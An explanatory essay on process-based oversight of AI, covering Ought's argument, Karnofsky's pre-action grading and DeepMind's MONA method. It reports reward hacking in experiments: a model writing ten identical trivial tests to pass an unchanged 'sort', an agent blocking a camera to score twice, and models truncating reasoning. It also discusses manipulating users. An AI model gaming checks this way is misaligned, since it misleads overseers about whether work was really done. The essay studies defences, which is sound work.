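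Zagzebski's comparison assumes that we know the espresso is good. Checks are rarely perfect, and when a check can be wrong, the claim's origin can still matter. Suppose a check passes every true claim and 1% of false ones. By Bayes' theorem, if a source is right half the time, a claim from it that passes is 99% likely to be true. If the source is right once in a thousand times, a claim that passes is only 9% likely to be true. With a check that passes only one false claim in a million, even the less reliable source's claims are 99.9% likely to be true once they pass. So the origin of a claim stops mattering only when the check's errors are much rarer than the source's true claims.

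A verified claim can also leave people without an explanation. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written it up in a way others can follow. Cătălin Badea has since published a walkthrough of Claude's operator for human readers. Mathematicians who already accept the theorem can learn from the walkthrough why the construction works, and perhaps how to use the idea elsewhere.

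If one in nine of a model's warnings is true, and the clinician's reference wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, a warning the reference confirms is about 93% likely to be true. She could get the same answer from the reference without the model, but only if she had thought to look up that pair.

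## What should overseers judge when outcomes are missing or can be gamed?

If a hospital asks a model how to ration antibiotics so that fewer bacteria resist them in twenty years, nobody can look up the answer, and the results will arrive too late to train the model. Results can also mislead, since a model rewarded for low rates of recorded resistance might recommend fewer laboratory tests, which would detect less resistance without reducing it. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose process-based oversight, which means judging and training AI systems by whether their steps make sense in advance, rather than by their results.

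### Ought's case

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising AI systems' reasoning in Ought's 2022 *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise a whole system for its final results. At the other, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each. An AI business adviser could learn from the returns on its past decisions, or learn to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. An adviser in the middle would use predicted returns only to choose between decisions that already looked about equally good.

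Dividing a system into parts isn't enough to make it process-based. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of the game, but its developers trained all the components together to earn reward. As a result, this component might not represent the game in a way a person would recognise.

Ought's workflow for iron supplements shows what supervising steps would involve. The system asks the same questions about every study it finds, such as whether it was a randomised trial and whether the participants resembled the person asking. If no study passes, it loosens the original question and searches again. People can demonstrate or grade each of these steps. The system could also break up the task itself, since people can supervise that step too. Uesato and colleagues mention a project that summarised whole books by supervising summaries of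 parts and then combining them. Asking people to judge summaries of entire books would have been far too expensive.

Ought argues that many important tasks provide no outcomes to learn from. Developers can easily measure whether a video kept someone watching or a short conversation changed someone's mind, but it is hard or impossible to measure whether a policy was wise or a thirty-year forecast was right. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will probably get good at persuading people before it gets good at helping them plan.

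Ought also argues that a capable enough system will eventually game its outcome measure, because no measure fully separates what seems good from what is good. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is the easiest way to a high score, a system optimised for the score will eventually do that, and Ought thinks the result could be catastrophic. This worry depends on how capable AI becomes, but the lack of data would be a problem even if the AI never cheated.

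Based on these considerations, Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists and rewarding the process otherwise. For example, rewarding the outcome makes sense in chip design, because a computer can measure a chip's area and power consumption, while judging each design choice takes rare expertise. The hospital's record of resistant infections may be reliable, but it is incomplete because it omits infections that nobody tested.

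### Grading a step before anyone takes it

Uesato and colleagues add an argument about tampering, which means corrupting the source of one's own feedback. An assistant that talks to the same person for months and earns reward for the total satisfaction she reports could do well by nudging her towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. If she instead rated each action separately, and each rating counted only towards that action, the assistant might still nudge her. But her happier ratings later on wouldn't count in favour of the nudge, so training would not reinforce it. Developers could also penalise any tampering they detect, but it is hard to tell whether an assistant has changed someone's tastes.

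Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, described a way to apply this to an AI that acts in the world. Byrnes (2023) reconstructs it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* after a long exchange with him. The AI thinks about what to do next, does it, and repeats. While it thinks, it has no access to the internet or to people. Now and then, overseers stop it just before it acts and grade the proposed action without carrying it out. They use the grade to adjust only the thinking that led to that proposal. If the AI proposes to send an email, for example, the email's later effects can't raise the grade.

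Karnofsky's aim was limited to preventing one problem. An AI might gain a little by slightly manipulating someone without anyone noticing. Training would reinforce the manipulation, which could become bolder and better hidden over time. Byrnes agrees that grading the AI's proposals before anyone acts on them prevents this.

Byrnes at first thought "process-based" was almost a trick, because each printed step is itself the outcome of a hidden computation. In Karnofsky's version, an AI may think for five hours in a way that nobody can follow and then propose one email, but training never rewards an action for its consequences. Ought wants to limit how much hidden computation a system does, and its safeguard is that people understand what each part of the system is for. An overseer could adopt either safeguard without the other.

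Byrnes says an AI trained in Karnofsky's way would be strange, like an employee who believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end just before she presses Send and that her boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. She would care about the recipient's reaction only to the extent that her boss might consider it.

### MONA

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed a similar idea into a training method and tested it. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through two or more steps that only work together.

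In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model in situation sᵢ learns to choose the action aᵢ with the highest expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

Here r is the reward for a step, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns nothing now can still be the best choice if it leads to large rewards later. MONA removes the later rewards and has the model maximise

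r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The overseer may ask the model to explain itself, consult a prediction market or commission a research project, but she may not wait to see how things turn out. This rules out labelling maths steps by how often continuations succeed. Farquhar and colleagues list ways of deciding approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

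| How the overseer scores an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help her finish the task herself | She rejects good actions that she couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the model continues | She may misjudge it |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
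| Finishes the task herself in a simulator and uses the score | The action may steer her into completing a hack without realising it |
| Lets the model finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Lets the model finish the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

A theorem in the paper explains why this matters, using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. A model has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, chains run from the action through every later situation to every later reward, so the model has an incentive to control all those situations and rewards. In MONA the later rewards don't count, so the model has an incentive to control only the current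 situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. If the overseer's approval depended on later results, an arrow would run from those results to the approval, and the incentive to control them would return.

The theorem doesn't remove the model's incentive to mislead the overseer about the action she is judging. It also concerns what training rewards, and the trained model may behave differently. A model could find by chance a hack whose first step happens to earn approval, or it could already tend to scheme for some other reason.

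### Ten copies of one test

Farquhar and colleagues first tried MONA on programming. Gemini 1.5 Flash read a problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. A second model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests covered the problem well. The solution's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The researchers also held back better tests to measure whether the solutions really worked.

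After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. For the sorting problem, it wrote ten identical tests, all using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed every test and was shorter than a real solution. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted properly. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary models earned higher rewards in training, but the MONA models did better on the held-back tests. Both methods used the same scores for each step.

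Test quality counted for one tenth as much as the solution. Suppose a model writes ten varied tests and its solution passes seven. Ignoring the small penalties, it earns 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. If it instead writes ten copies of a trivial, correct test and passes them all, it earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with the whole sum, so it favours the trivial ones, whereas MONA credits the tests with 0.1 in both cases.

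So training with MONA gave the model no reason to prefer either trivial or varied tests. It presumably kept writing fairly varied tests because it had learned to do so before the experiment. A model that started out writing trivial tests might have kept writing them. The researchers had also told the model to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little to learn from training, and they think the instruction affected its learning in subtle ways.

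### When step scores add up

Process supervision doesn't necessarily prevent this, because developers often train the model to maximise the sum of its step scores. Maximising the sum can even encourage a model not to attempt the problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on OpenAI's human labels for steps in maths solutions, then used its scores to train another model by reinforcement learning. The reward model gave high scores to opening steps that laid out a plan. Mistakes came later, when the model being trained tried to carry out the plan, so training made planning more likely and solving less likely. That model learned to write out its thinking and stop. In other cases, it cut its answers to a single step or none.

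Their remedy was to judge a solution by its worst step. Training collapsed almost from the start when they summed the step scores. When they used the lowest score instead, the model did about as well as one trained on checked answers and needed only 30% as many training steps. Also checking answers for a tenth of the training data reduced the hacking further and produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% across five maths benchmarks.

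Taking the minimum doesn't remove the incentive that MONA targets, though. In the programming example, a model that writes varied tests scoring 1 and then a solution scoring 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7. With trivial tests followed by a perfect score, it gets 1, so it would still do better by cheating. Adding more kinds of reward may not help either. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that each extra component gives a model something new to exploit.

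### The blocked camera

In another experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 16 squares that contained two boxes and a hole. It earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going into the hole. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

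The approval came from a program that had access to the intended solution and could calculate exactly how much each move would help. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, then tried replacing this perfect overseer with a learned one. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled runs, one to predict the intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

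| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The result with perfect approval shows that the method can work, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it could retrain an agent that began by always cheating. But an overseer who can score every move perfectly has little need for a new training method. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent often needed to look several moves ahead to do the task well, though even with large errors they found a setting that worked without hacking.

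Heath's 0.0% result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The agent usually failed to push even one box into the hole, so in those runs it couldn't have cheated by pushing in two. Heath also trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most setups once. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to cheat.

### Objections and replies

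Ought concedes that systems trained end to end have tended to beat those built from separately designed parts. In vision and language, for example, developers replaced carefully designed parts with large networks that worked much better. Even a well-organised workflow is under pressure to change, because developers can nearly always improve its overall score by adjusting all the parts together. The parts then no longer do what their labels suggest. Ought hopes a workflow could include a checker that rejects such changes, but admits this would protect only that one system.

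Ought's better reply is that end-to-end training needs outcomes, and those of twenty-year plans arrive too late. DeepSeek succeeded without step rewards mainly on tasks where a program could check the answer. Developers might still train a model on such tasks and then use it for planning, hoping that its skill carries over. That may well work, but the overseer would still need some reason to think the skill had carried over.

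Training on outcomes can also remove the reasoning that an overseer hoped to read. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward for picking the better of two research ideas and for using the right format. Late in training, its output shrank to nine tokens with no reasoning, while its rewards recovered to about their earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking. The change did little harm to the picks, but it left overseers no reasons to check.

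Another objection is that people can't assess steps they don't understand. Byrnes imagines that an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor would have to understand much of the design so far to know that. To train the AI well, she would also have to prefer this question to thousands of others that look just as sensible. And if the AI says it is unsure about laser safety rules and wants to buy a $225 manual, she can't tell whether it is really unsure.

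Farquhar and colleagues would have the overseer choose steps no larger than she can evaluate accurately, possibly with help from other people or AI systems. If she withholds approval from whatever she can't follow, her ignorance makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous. This works only if she can tell when she doesn't understand something. In Li and colleagues' study, a jury of three models accepted a fluent but mistaken analysis of a computer program.

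Overseers who withhold approval from strategies they can't understand will also lose some good ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would struggle to find such a move. But they argue that the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins must be good. If a model recommends a baffling antibiotic policy that scores well, however, the hospital may not be able to tell whether the policy is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the score.

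The MONA paper also proves that its method can do better than imitating an expert. Suppose approval equals the reward the expert would earn after each action. The model then picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert will take over, and by doing this at every step it does at least as well as the expert. But performance here is measured by the reward the designers wrote down. If that reward is flawed and the expert exploits the flaw, the approval will favour exploiting it too.

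Byrnes thinks training a powerful AI this way could limit it so much that it would achieve nothing significant. He assumes the AI learns mostly by reinforcement, somewhat as a brain does, and says his view might not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because monitoring still catches most of the harm. They think it could be worth using when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

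MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. Flattering a user is another single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such hacks are usually easier to catch, because everything the overseer needs to see is in one place. This is true of the code, but less true of a persuasive falsehood.

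Finally, a complex workflow might be harder to predict than a system trained for a known outcome. People can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without predicting any of its moves, but a workflow can go wrong even if every step looks sensible. For example, Ought's workflow keeps only randomised trials and analyses of them, which seems like good practice. But such trials are often too small to detect rare harms, which doctors often learn about from other kinds of study. The workflow could therefore discard the evidence that a supplement is unsafe and report that it is safe. A person could find and fix this mistake much more easily in a workflow than in a network trained end to end, but only after someone notices that the answer is wrong.

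### How does an overseer know that good steps lead to the truth?

Ought compares process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, although they had never seen it unfold in space. Ought also mentions archaeologists, who estimate the age of stone tools from traces of the Earth's past magnetic field in the surrounding sediment. But in both cases, people relied on tested parts to judge a whole that they couldn't test. The engineers had tested the telescope's parts on the ground, and geologists had dated the changes in the magnetic field by other methods.

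An overseer of AI can often see that a piece of arithmetic is correct, but she can't tell just by thinking about it that randomised trials are better evidence than anecdotes. People learned this partly by comparing the conclusions of different methods with what turned out to be true. Her approval therefore depends on past results, even if she never looks at the results of the step she is judging.

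MONA, a form of process-based oversight, forbids rewarding an action for its own consequences, but it doesn't forbid testing overseers' judgment against outcomes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts about the coming year, and overseers approve or reject the reasoning behind each one. If 80% of the approved forecasts come true and 55% of the rejected ones do, approval is a useful sign of truth. If both groups do equally well, approval doesn't help identify true forecasts, however sensible the approved reasoning looks. Even a good result would leave some doubt about twenty-year plans, since reasoning that works over one year might fail over twenty.

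If developers use such tests to keep rewriting the rules for approval until the approved plans score well, they are optimising for outcomes again, only more slowly. This is often fine, and medicine improves its guidelines in much the same way. It becomes dangerous when the model can influence the measured results, because the developers may then choose rules that approve plans that manipulate those results.

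### People who answer for their process

Psychologists have run experiments on a similar choice for human judges. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported in 1996 that people who expected to explain how they reached their judgements generally judged better than people who expected to answer only for accuracy. This may be because pressure to be right makes people anxious without helping them work out what to do differently.

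In a larger and longer experiment, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their accuracy, for how they reasoned, for both, or for neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge, which helped others forecast more accurately. Answering for both led to better forecasts than answering for reasoning alone, and to better sharing than answering for accuracy alone.

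This fits the rule Uesato and colleagues proposed. The tournament's questions had clear answers that arrived within months, and the forecasters could hardly change world events to improve their scores. We can't conclude from this result what to do about questions that take decades to resolve, or about a forecaster who can influence the answer. Holding a person accountable also affects her much less than training affects a model, because she brings her own habits and values to the task, whereas training changes the model itself.

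### What the records keep

An overseer needs a record of a process to judge it afterwards. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically while they run. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor how a system is working. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

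Similar records from the clinic's program could show which version was running, whether it looked up warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, what it found, and whether a pharmacist saw the warning. An investigator could then tell whether the reference lacked an entry or someone ignored a warning. The logs wouldn't show why the model gave the entry the weight it did. Saving the model's written reasoning would help only to the extent that it reflected how the model actually reached its answer.

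The Act generally requires companies to keep these logs for at least six months, which is probably long enough to investigate a patient's bleeding. But if a hospital deleted its logs after six months, it would have no record of the model's steps when the results of its antibiotic plan became known twenty years later.
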